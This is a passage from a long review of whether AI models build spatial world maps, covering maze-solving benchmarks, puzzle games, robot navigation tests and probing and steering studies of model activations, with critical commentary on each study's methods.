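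Longer training helps as well. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model for six passes over the same random walks, because they found that the original study's single pass was not enough. The model scored 65% on compression and completed 85% of rides when detours occurred on 75% of turns. Another version also had to predict its own next internal state, which encourages a model to keep a compact record of where it is. It scored 71% on compression and completed 95% of rides with the same rate of detours, and the map the researchers drew from its rides had only scattered, mostly local errors. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several turns ahead also improved compression and resistance to detours, though detours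 occurred on only 1% of turns.

One result from Teoh and colleagues counts against using compression to predict how a model will handle detours. A model trained with a different method, JTP, scored 32% on compression, half the ordinary model's score, yet completed 87% of the rides with detours. Vafa and colleagues had taken the match between compression scores and detour performance as evidence that their metrics worked.

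The evidence for a good internal map applies only to models trained on random walks. In the shortest-paths model, Beckmann and colleagues could identify 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 99.6% in the random-walks model. Vafa and colleagues had reported that a probe found the shortest-paths model's current intersection in 91% of cases. The 12.7% and 91% figures measure different things, since a probe can do well on average by being right about the busiest intersections. The shortest-paths model did encode the direction of the destination, accurate to about 26 degrees. This direction and learned patterns of how good routes continue seem to have been enough for the model to find the shortest path 97% of the time, as long as nothing forced the taxi off its route.

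## Solving mazes by written search

A maze drawn on squared paper is a network in which each open square links to the open squares beside it. To solve a maze from a picture, a model has to identify these links and then find a route through them. By April 2026, the best multimodal models could do this for most small mazes, as long as they could write at length before answering. Their writing looks like a search through possible routes, which raises the question of whether they solve mazes as people do.

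### Breadth-first search on nine squares

Breadth-first search, which CogEval's prompts described to GPT-4, checks places in order of their distance from the start. On a small maze, the whole procedure fits in a few lines. Here the solver can move up, down, left or right:

| A (start) | B (wall) | C (treasure) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I |

Next to each square on its list, the solver notes which square it came from:

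1. One move: D, from A.
2. Two moves: E and G, from D.
3. Three moves: F and H, from E. (G also leads to H, but H is already on the list.)
4. Four moves: C and I, from F.

The treasure is at C. Tracing the notes back from C gives F, E, D and A, so the shortest route is down, right, right, up. A solver that ignored the wall would answer "right, right".

Breadth-first search lists each square at most once, so a 7-by-7 maze needs no more than 49 entries. Writing out whole routes and comparing them can take far longer. Without walls, a 3-by-3 grid has 12 routes between opposite corners that never visit a square twice, and a 7-by-7 grid has more than 575 million. Walls remove most of these routes, but trying the rest one at a time can still take pages of writing.

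### A hundred maze pictures

Rodríguez Salgado, an independent researcher, created MazeBench, a test of 110 computer-generated maze images. Each shows a player, a treasure, walls and sometimes traps on a grid from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20 squares. The model must say whether the player can reach the treasure, how long the shortest route is, and which moves to make. It may not use code or other tools, and it gets no partial credit.

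He ran 21 combinations of model and reasoning budget, though the paper's own count is 19. The table shows how many of the 100 main mazes some of the models solved. A dash marks a combination he did not run.

| Model | No reasoning | Low budget | Medium budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | – |

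Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons before answering, solved 79.

In 28 of the 100 mazes, the player cannot reach the treasure, so the correct answer is that no route exists. A program that always gave this answer would have scored 28, nearly twice the score of GPT-5.5 without reasoning and about the same as Claude Opus 4.7. The lowest scores are therefore partly due to models that often answered that a route existed when none did. GPT-5.4 without reasoning made this mistake on 25 of the 28 mazes.

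Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved all eight mazes that had few or no walls. In another group of 15 mazes, most of which had walls on about a quarter of the squares, GPT-5.5 solved only two and GPT-5.4 only one. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that the models saw the mazes correctly and failed at planning. The nearly empty mazes are weak evidence for this, since a model can solve them without locating many walls. The scores with reasoning are better evidence. With a low reasoning budget, GPT-5.5 solved all 15 mazes in the second group, so it must have been able to get enough information about the walls from the pictures.

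### Copying the picture, then searching

According to Rodríguez Salgado, every model first turns the picture into a written grid, row by row, and then traces routes through that grid in words.

The transcripts he quotes all come from Claude models, whose reasoning appears in their output. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 lists the walls and open squares in each row of a maze, starts a route, finds that it hits a wall, and tries another. It then compares the lengths of several candidate routes and settles on an answer of 11 moves. This is closer to trial and error than to the breadth-first search named in the paper's title, because breadth-first search would not need to compare finished routes.

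Opus 4.6 had also misread the picture, writing the 8-by-8 maze as a 10-by-10 grid. Even a perfect search through the wrong grid will rarely find the right route. In two other examples, the model again added two rows and two columns, taking a 5-by-5 maze for 7 by 7 and a 9-by-9 maze for 11 by 11.

Rodríguez Salgado gave two Claude models the correct grid as text to separate errors in reading the picture from errors in searching the maze. With the same low reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 mazes instead of 31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 instead of 2. Their main weakness was therefore reading the picture. With the text grid, they did nearly as well as the best OpenAI models did with pictures.

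The evidence about how GPT-5.5 solves mazes is less direct. It solved more of them when it could write more, which is consistent with a written search but also with other step-by-step methods. Rodríguez Salgado also told GPT-5.4 to trace the path by eye, without building a grid or searching in text. It solved 17 of 20 mazes, compared with 19 under the usual instructions, a difference too small to mean much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started listing rows despite receiving the same instructions.

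GPT-5.5 solved only 4 of the 10 largest mazes, which were 20 by 20. Three of those four had no route, so it found a correct route in only one of the seven mazes that had one. Rodríguez Salgado thinks long routes exceed what the model can write, since copying out the grid alone takes 400 entries, but only two of the six failed answers reached the output limit. In another, the model wrongly declared the maze impossible, and in the remaining three it gave the correct route length but listed moves that the scoring did not accept.

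Some of those three routes may have been correct, because the scoring program stored at most 50 shortest routes per maze. If a maze has six separate places where two ways round are equally short, it has 2⁶ = 64 shortest routes, and the program would reject 14 of them. The result of 4 out of 10 is therefore weak evidence of a limit on written search.

### One maze in two text formats

How well a model solves a maze can also depend heavily on the text format. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented mazes either as a list of links, such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)", or as a grid of characters with "#" for a wall. They asked models for the shortest path, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on fifty 5-by-5 mazes.

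| Model | Links, direct | Grid, direct | Links, step by step | Grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 34 | 86 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 16 | 74 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 |

Li and colleagues argue that a model with an abstract understanding of the maze would do equally well with both formats, and they take their results to suggest that models rely on methods tied to one format. But a model that receives the grid first has to find the links that a search needs, while the list already contains them. Neither format was easier in every condition, though, because Gemini did better with the grid when it answered directly.

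The grids or the scoring may also be faulty. Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's grid scores hardly changed with the prompt. On 7-by-7 grids, Gemini scored 16% with each of three prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored 16%, 16% and 14%. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat did better on grids with step-by-step reasoning, but no model scored above 38% at any grid size with any prompt. Scores would be capped like this if most of the grids had no answer that the scoring would accept. In the paper's example grid, walls block the exit on every side, so no route exists. This may only be a mistake in the illustration, but running breadth-first search on the test grids would show whether they had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% on Rodríguez Salgado's text grids, so a character grid need not be an obstacle, at least for a larger model.

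The study also tested whether models reuse their earlier work. Each model answered four questions in a row about distances in one maze, and the fourth question repeated the first. Gemini wrote out its breadth-first search again, while Claude Haiku often referred to its earlier analysis and gave a short answer. The paper's summary, that models treat repeated questions as independent, is therefore not true of every model tested.

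A second test of reuse is less convincing. The mazes have corners A, B, C and D and a centre M, and the last question is whether B is closer to C or to M. The researchers hoped that models would build on two earlier questions, but those concern the distances from A to M, A to B, D to M and D to C. The last question is about two different distances, so even a person who understood the maze perfectly might work them out from scratch.

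Telling a model where it is can help it search a maze. In an older study, Guimaraes (2025) compared OpenAI's o1-mini with people and mice. The model found no rewards when it received only text describing what was in front, behind, left and right. When the text also gave its coordinates and heading, which an animal could estimate by path integration, it found a few within 600 steps but still did worse than people and mice.

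### Routes that have to obey rules

Breadth-first search finds a shortest route, but some puzzles require a longer one. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Spatial-Gym, in which the player draws a line along the edges of a board's squares from a start to an exit. The line cannot touch itself and must also obey rules, such as passing through certain dots, separating stones of different colours, or dividing the board into regions that fit given shapes.

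The study tested eight models with publicly available weights and none of the leading closed models. At every step, the software listed the legal moves and the model chose one. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16.0% of the 500 puzzles, while people solved 98.0% of the same puzzles in an earlier study.

The 82-point gap is a poor measure of the ability to find a way to the exit. GPT-OSS reached the exit in 85% of its attempts but usually broke a rule. A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, always reached the exit but solved only 6.4% of the puzzles, because it ignored every rule except the one about gaps in the grid. Choosing legal moves at random solved 2.4%. The puzzles are hard because a solver must choose among many possible lines. A board of 6 by 6 squares has 7 by 7 corner points, which allow more than 575 million lines between opposite corners.

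Several of the rules are spatial. To judge whether a region will fit a shape, a player has to see how the next stretch of line will divide the board. Kaesberg and colleagues think that choosing one move at a time distracts the stronger models from such planning. GPT-OSS solved 21.6% of the puzzles when it wrote the whole line in a single answer. When it could choose moves one at a time and take them back, it reached the exit more often but solved only about 10%. The researchers found that models took moves back mostly to shorten their lines, which removed detours that the rules required.

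Adding a picture lowered accuracy here too. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open multimodal model, solved 10.2% of the puzzles from text alone and 2.8% from text plus a picture. The model still had all the text, so it must have used the picture badly, or the picture must have interfered with how it used the text.

### Do people search too?

Rodríguez Salgado argues that high scores on MazeBench are not evidence of human-like spatial understanding. In his view, people see the way through a maze in seconds, without listing squares, and should not need much more effort as the maze gets harder. But he did not time anyone, and he lists measuring human times as future work.

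In the earlier study of the Spatial-Gym puzzles, people took up to 13 times longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones, while the models barely wrote more. Kaesberg and colleagues also say that people naturally try moves and take them back when a mistake becomes clear. The hard puzzles had more complicated rules as well as larger boards, so these times do not show how people would do on plain mazes. But people also put more effort into harder puzzles, so a model that does the same is not, by that fact alone, using an inhuman method.

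The claim that models are slower has better support. In *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Migdał and Grabowski tested models on the first two stages of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules. The two models in the title solved almost every level but took much longer than people. They may still search in the same way as people. A model that writes "E, from D" may be doing the same thing as a person who traces a path with a finger, and the difference in time could arise because writing down every step is slow.

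The written grid is also more spatial than the word "text" suggests. It records which squares lie beside each other, in which direction and how far apart, so a reader could redraw the maze from it. In that respect, it is an allocentric map. What the model lacks, at least without reasoning, is a way to get from the picture to the route without writing this map down. (Whether a different method implies a different internal representation is a separate question.)

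Written search suits mazes made of squares unusually well, but not tangled lines, which have no rows or columns to copy. In January 2026 results from a BabyVision line-tracing task, most models scored zero while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. The zeros are consistent with models depending on grids, but Gemini's score shows that at least one model could follow a line without an obvious grid.

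To compare the methods directly, researchers could give people and models pairs of mazes with equally long shortest routes but different numbers of dead ends. Solvers who search should need more time or text for the maze with more dead ends, because they have more to rule out, but solvers who see the route at a glance should not.

### Games without instructions

MazeBench gives the model the meaning of each symbol and the destination. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize, the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. GPT-5.5, which solved 96 of the MazeBench mazes, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*.

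GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories.

The notes work as small symbolic models of each game. One lists the turn number, the player's position (24, 20) and heading (west), and that the player is carrying nothing. Others list the coordinates of controls, or the order in which to lengthen and shorten parts of a mechanism. A navigator needs a position and heading in fixed coordinates to relate a new view to an old one, and GPT-6 Astra wrote both down without being told to draw a map. However, ARC Prize picked these examples for their precision, and they do not show how much of the score depended on such notes.

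Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This measure counts moves but not the thinking between them. A model that compares many routes in text before moving will look efficient, so the result is as consistent with written search as with a quick grasp of the layout. The games also test whether a player can work out rules and goals, so the overall score should not be read as a measure of spatial ability.

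The effect of the reasoning budget depended on what the model could keep:

| Reasoning budget | Only chosen notes kept | Hidden reasoning also kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Highest | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra kept its earlier reasoning, the size of its reasoning budget made almost no difference. But on single mazes, GPT-5.5 had solved 15 without reasoning and 92 with a low budget. A game lasts many turns, so a model may have time to work things out gradually even if it reasons little on each one. OpenAI reports that keeping earlier reasoning also helped the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game when no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

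In a separate test, Astra could run its own code. For a maze-like game with guards, it wrote maze_solver.py, then added other programs for combat and moving patrols. A program can search thousands of squares without losing its place, so it avoids the main problems of searching in words. ARC Prize points out that the results then reflect the model and its tools together, and that the people it tested had no such tools.

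Astra scored only 14 out of 100 on a different maze test, by Jonathan and David Pappas (2026), which is also called MazeBench. This score can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 96 because the models took different tests, and Rodríguez Salgado ran his in March and April 2026, months before Astra's release. Astra can still navigate some environments. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how it finished a three-dimensional puzzle game, with screenshots and its own position as input, though the enthusiast who ran the experiment does not consider it a benchmark.

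### Crossing a warehouse

Finding a way past obstacles was the easy part of a November 2026 test in which nine AI models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with a camera on its head. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave them ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks in warehouse navigation, which required walking around packages without moving them.

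The models wrote code to direct the robot rather than controlling each step, and a separate controller kept it balanced. They had five practice runs per task, after which they could save instructions for themselves. The room layouts and lighting changed for the scored runs, so a model could not simply replay a memorised route. But its code could include a route-finding program like the one Astra wrote for the maze game, so full marks do not show whether the model or the program planned the route. Every model got the same score, so the results also do not show which one navigates best.

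The same models did badly at handling objects. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. The researchers identified grasping as a persistent problem. Overall scores ranged from 29.1 to 71.0 out of 100, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest, so the models differed widely on other tasks despite their equal navigation scores.

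Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that leading models could not control a humanoid robot without software already trained to move it. But on a good run, a general-purpose chat model could write and download its own tools and walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze.

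## Spatial information inside the models

A model's answers and the maps it writes are indirect evidence of how it represents places. Researchers can get more direct evidence from its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They test whether they can calculate a position from these numbers and whether changing them changes the model's answer.

### Reading positions with a probe

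The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation for one token at one layer, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted position, and $W$ and $b$ are weights and constants that researchers fit to examples with known positions. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (0.5, 2, −1), and the weights for latitude are 10, 20 and 4, with a constant of 5. The predicted latitude is 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 2 + 4 × (−1) + 5 = 46 degrees.

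Researchers then test the probe on examples left out of its training. The usual score is R², which is 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the probe does no better than always predicting the average position. On these examples, R² can fall slightly below 0.

Gurnee and Tegmark produced the first well-known result of this kind in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Meta's Llama 2, a text-only model, the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained probes to predict their latitude and longitude from its activations. With the largest version of the model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.36 for places within New York City.

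The model may only have memorised which country each place belongs to. A probe could then learn coordinates for each country, and the map would be in the probe's weights instead of in the model. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. On a scale where random placement scores 0.5, the average error for those countries rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model itself represents location. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from random. Earlier studies had recovered rough coordinates from how often place names occur together in text, so a good fit may reflect many memorised associations.

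A good fit also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Someone could estimate last month's rainfall from a shop's umbrella sales, even though the till doesn't use rainfall to add up a bill.

### Changing the activations

A stronger test is to change an activation and see whether the answer changes to match. In one version, called patching, researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a cup to the left of a plate in the first and to the right in the second. They copy an activation from the second run into the first and let the model finish. If the answer switches from "left" to "right", the copied activation contained information about position that affected the answer.

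In another version, called steering, researchers add a set of numbers to the activation, such as the average difference between activations for objects on the right and on the left. Any large change can disturb an answer, so a fair test compares the effect with that of adding random numbers of the same overall size. Beckmann and colleagues' edits to the taxi model's represented position passed this kind of test.

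### Three kinds of task in small language models

An and colleagues applied both methods to their three kinds of spatial task. Questions about combining relations involved two objects that no single statement linked. Transformation questions gave a starting direction and a series of turns. Position-tracking questions gave a starting point of (0, 0, 0), followed by moves, reflections, rotations and scaling in three dimensions.

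For each kind of task and each language (English, Chinese and Arabic), they fitted probes on 2,000 questions and tested them on 200 others. The table shows the English results for the two instruction-trained models, with the R² from whichever layer gave the best fit.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B, R² | Llama-3-8B, correct answers | Llama-3-8B, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining relations | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
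| Following turns | 28% | −0.01 | 2% | −0.01 |
| Tracking a position | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

The probes fitted Llama's activations as well as they fitted Qwen's, although Llama answered almost nothing correctly, probably because it didn't reply in the required format. So the amount of spatial information in a model's activations is a poor guide to its score.

Even the best fits in the table are weak. For position in Qwen, an R² of 0.40 corresponded to a typical error of 2.8 units, compared with about 3.6 for always guessing the average position. For turns, the probes found no sign of the current direction at any layer, which is consistent with scores close to chance (25%). The models' wrong answers on turns favoured common directions such as north and east.

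An and colleagues report that spatial information was strongest in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the end. They conclude that models build a spatial representation but don't preserve it until they answer. The paper's figures for individual layers are too unreliable to place the peak exactly. For position tracking in Qwen, the peak is about 0.25 at layer 16 in the text but 0.40 at layer 20 in the table. For the version of Qwen without instruction training, the table lists layer 31 as the best for relations and positions, but the model has only 28 layers.

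To test whether the information affected answers, the researchers changed one step in a position-tracking question, such as "move left" to "move right", and copied the resulting activations into the original run. This shifted the model's output towards the answer to the changed question. The effect was strongest when they copied activations in layers 14 to 18. They describe the shift as systematic but don't report how often the answer switched. Copying in the last layers had little effect, perhaps because the position had already reached the token that produces the answer, so this result doesn't show that the model had lost the position by then.

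They also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on position tracking and 29% on turns, while removing other features made almost no difference. The result for turns is hard to interpret because Qwen could hardly do that task to begin with. Its accuracy started at 28%, so the 29% drop must be relative, to about 20%.

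Only 12% to 18% of the features were shared between different kinds of task. An and colleagues contrast this with biological cognitive maps, in which one representation supports many uses. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of task, and two autoencoders can represent the same information with different features, so the low overlap is only modest evidence that the models lack a shared map.

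### From the picture to the words

In a multimodal model, information about position has to go through more steps than in a text-only model. The vision encoder has to extract it from the picture, and the language model has to connect it to the right object and pass it to the token that produces the answer.

For simple pictures, the encoder preserves information about where objects are. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used pictures of three objects in a row or column. Probes fitted to the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model identified each object's place in the order almost perfectly. For objects in a row, the vectors for the background above and below each object also indicated whether it was on the left, in the middle or on the right.

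To test whether the language model used this information, the researchers took vectors from one picture and put them into another. For example, one picture might show red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the other might show them in reverse order. The researchers replaced the red square's vectors in the first picture with the red square's vectors from the second, and did the same for blue. The colours stayed in place, but each outer square now had position information from the opposite side. Qwen2-VL-7B's answer about which square was left of the green one switched from red to blue when the researchers also replaced the vectors for the background above and below the squares, but did not reliably switch when they replaced only those for the squares.

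*Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) likewise found that the parts of an image that most influenced an answer often lay outside the object in question. A model that seems to attend to the wrong region may therefore still be using information about the right object.

Cui and colleagues then removed the position information from the encoder's output but kept the colours. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected by chance, so its language model could partly reconstruct the order by itself. Pixtral-12B, which scored only 55% before the change, was an exception because its language model seemed to work out the order with little help from the encoder.

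If a model fails because the encoder's signal is too weak, strengthening the signal should help. To test this, the researchers added the probes' directions to every image vector for ordinary photographs, without telling the model where the objects were. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. These figures are upper limits, because they tried many strengths and counted a mistake as corrected if any of them worked. When they fixed the strength beforehand and used other photographs, the probes' directions corrected 33 of 114 mistakes across the two models (29%), and random directions corrected 16 (14%). So some mistakes came from a weak signal, but most had other causes or needed a different correction.

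### From the object's word to the answer

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced how spatial information moves through the language model. They ran models on pairs of mirrored photographs and swapped activations between the two runs. The answer changed when they swapped the activations of image tokens at early layers or text tokens at later ones. In a narrow band of middle layers, swapping only the activations of the word for the object, such as "dog", was enough to change the answer. Information about position therefore seems to pass from the image to the object's word, and then to the answer.

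Researchers extracted the position signal by placing each object in all 16 cells of a 4-by-4 grid. For each cell, they took the activation of the object's word and subtracted the word's average over all 16 cells, leaving the part that depends on position, which they then averaged over many objects. Steering 11 models with this signal reversed their preference between the right and wrong relation in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random numbers of the same size. The signal clearly affects answers, but changes this large can also reverse many answers just by disturbing the model.

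In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) studied when the same kind of signal reaches the answer. They asked ten open models which quarter of a picture an object was in and steered the object's word towards another quarter. When the models had to answer with only a letter, steering in the first few layers had almost no effect, but steering in the middle layers moved the answer to the intended quarter more often than random steering did. The difference was 15.6 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32.5 points in DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B, the largest effect.

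Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the effect to less than 1 point in eight of the ten models. When the prompt asked the models to describe where the object was in the picture, the effect was positive in all ten. Wang and Xu think abstract reasoning in words prevents the object's word from influencing the answer, while describing the picture allows it to.

Their other results suggest that the block is only partial. They had measured which answer letter the model favoured immediately after the prompt, when a model about to reason in writing isn't yet choosing a letter. When they repeated the test in three models at the point where the answer letter appeared, steering raised the score of the intended letter. Steering towards wrong quarters also changed complete answers, lowering accuracy by 8 to 21 points in nine of the ten models when they answered directly. When models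 were told to think step by step, it still lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three that had kept reasonable scores.

In Janus-Pro-7B, steering strongly changed the model's preferred letter immediately after the prompt, but did not change its accuracy when it wrote a full answer. Such measurements are therefore limited, because a signal can influence one step of the calculation without determining the model's final answer.

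### Right information, wrong answer

The most important case for interpreting low scores is a model that has the right information but gives the wrong answer. Leonard and Murray's model was probably such a case before they trained it with perspective tokens.

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, looked for such cases by replacing the picture with a plain grey one and asking the same questions. If the score doesn't change, the model was not getting its answers from the picture. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about where one object is relative to another, as seen from the camera. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

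| Relation | Correct according to a probe | Correct answers, real picture | Correct answers, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% |

The model clearly used the picture to tell left from right. The probe was most accurate for above and below, but removing the picture made no difference to the model's answers. The model answered "above" in nearly every case where this was right and in most cases where it was wrong.

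Successful steering is not enough to show that a model is using the image. Strengthening the vertical signal raised the score on above and below from 59% to 79%, which could suggest that steering had released knowledge the model was not using. But with the grey picture, the same change raised the score by almost as much, 19 points.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe was reading the model's habit of answering "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe identified with 94% accuracy whether "above" was the right answer, and a fixed habit would be the same in either case. The probe may have used the names of the objects, since a ceiling lamp is usually above a rug. It may also have found information from the picture that the model did not use. Testing a probe on activations from grey pictures would help separate these explanations.

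For depth, the model did worse with the picture than without it, so it must have been getting some information from the picture and using it in reverse. Among 14 open models, those that could reliably tell left from right all scored at or below chance on depth. In the InternVL3 family, depth scores fell from 38% to 31% to 28% as the models got larger. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the activation by about half a turn raised the score from 21% to 77%. Reversing every answer would have given 79%, so the model had nearly all the information it needed.

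These results may reflect the test as much as the models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used depth correctly on two other tests, including one on judging which object was closer to the camera. Liao and colleagues suggest that the models learned a convention for "front" and "back" that conflicts with the test's. If the test counts the object farther from the camera as the one in front, as Hausa speakers usually would, a model that follows the English convention will get the answers backwards, and better depth perception will lower its score.

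Asking about "closer" and "farther" instead raised the score only from 28.1% to 32.7%, which the researchers take as evidence that wording is not the cause. But if they replaced "front" with "closer", the reworded questions would have kept the reversed answers. Asking people the same questions would show whether the labels are the problem. Either way, a score of 31% on this test is not evidence that the model can't tell which of two objects is nearer.

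## What the failures do and do not show about location

The case that models lack a human-like map of places usually has three steps:

1. A human-like map lets its owner take shortcuts, work out the view from another position and correct the record when something moves.
2. Models often fail at these tasks.
3. Models therefore lack such a map.

Momennejad and colleagues made a cautious version of this argument in CogEval. They expected a model without a cognitive map to plan badly, and when the models did plan badly, they wrote only that the lack of a map could be the reason. In SPACE, Ramakrishnan and colleagues rely on the first step of the argument when they call finding shortcuts a key indicator of the ability to build a map.

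The argument has two weak points. A model with a good map may fail for some other reason, and people's maps may be worse than the first step assumes.

### How much a failure proves

How strongly a failure counts against a map depends on how often a model *with* a map would fail the same test:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{no map})}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{map})}$$

Suppose models without a map fail 90% of the time and models with a map fail 10% of the time. The ratio of the failure rates is 9, so someone who started with even odds should be 90% sure, after seeing a model fail, that it has no map. But if the pictures are so hard to read that models with a map fail 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.125, and the same person should be only 53% sure.

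A model with a map might still fail because it did not see the scene correctly. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that models reliably recognise objects, colours and simple relations but fail when they have to combine several cues. *Spatial-DISE* (2025) classed 145 of 200 mistakes (72.5%) as reasoning errors, made after the model had read the picture and the question correctly. This classification is only as reliable as the evidence about what the model saw, because a model can name every object in a picture and still get their depths wrong.

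A model may also have the right information and not use it. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) found that GPT-4 could write out the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but gave the wrong direction from one to the other. Here the model's answers show that it had the information, so no probe of its internal activations is needed.

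Finally, the test may count a reasonable reading of "in front" as wrong, or require a long series of moves that a model can get wrong even if it represents the layout correctly.

| Explanation of the failure | Comparison that would detect it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not see the scene correctly | Give it the same scene in text, or ask simple questions about positions and depth in the picture | It does well with the text, or gets the simple questions wrong |
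| It has the information but does not use it | Read the information with a probe and change it, or ask the model for the relevant facts separately | The probe or the stated facts are right where the answer is wrong, and changing the information corrects the answer |
| The test is unsuited to it | Change the wording, answer format or wrong options but keep the geometry, and give people the same test | The score changes a lot, or people fail too |

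The first comparison, between text and picture inputs, has already explained many failures. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, solved nearly three times as many mazes from text grids as from pictures. But a text grid also supplies exact positions, so the higher score with text does not show that slightly better vision alone would let the model solve the picture mazes.

### The Four Mountains Test

Frey (2026), in *4MT-VLM*, varied both the viewpoint and the wrong options in an adaptation of the Four Mountains Test, which doctors use to examine patients' spatial memory. A patient studies a picture of a landscape, then picks out the same landscape from four pictures taken from a new viewpoint, with different colours and textures. People with damage to the hippocampus or early Alzheimer's disease score lower.

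Frey gave 100 questions to 16 models and one person. In 20 questions, the viewpoint stayed the same and only the appearance changed. In the other 80, the camera moved around the landscape by 45 to 180 degrees. Guessing would score 25%.

| | Same viewpoint | New viewpoint | New viewpoint, very different wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100% | 82% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 31% | 55% |
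| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 39% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90% | 19% | 25% |

To recognise a landscape from the original viewpoint, a model needs only the arrangement of the peaks within the picture, from left to right and top to bottom. To recognise it from the side, the model also needs to know how far away each peak is. GPT-5.6 Luna could therefore have scored 100% on the original view and 31% on the side view because it misjudged depth, without having any trouble imagining a new viewpoint. Frey goes too far in concluding that perception is not the problem because a model that recognises the original view must have seen what it needed. Asking the models which peaks were nearer would help to show whether they misjudge depth or have trouble imagining a new viewpoint.

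The last column of the table tests whether the wrong options were too similar. Frey measured how much two landscapes differ by turning one until it matched the other as closely as possible, then averaging the distances left between matching peaks:

$$D = \min_{\varphi}\ \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \lVert R(\varphi)\,p_k - q_k \rVert$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the positions of the four peaks in the two landscapes, and $R(\varphi)$ turns the first landscape by the angle $\varphi$. In the main test, the closest wrong option typically differed from the right one by 6.8 metres. When Frey raised this to 31.4 metres and left everything else unchanged, Gemini's score rose from 39% to 85%. A model with no information about the layout could not have gained so much. This result fits Frey's conclusion that such models have a coarse map better than the conclusion that they have none.

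A cognitive graph could also produce some of the gain, since knowing which peaks are adjacent may be enough when the alternatives are very different. None of the open models Frey tested this way improved significantly, so the result does not hold for models in general. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are also not the strongest models of autumn 2026.

### When success shows a map

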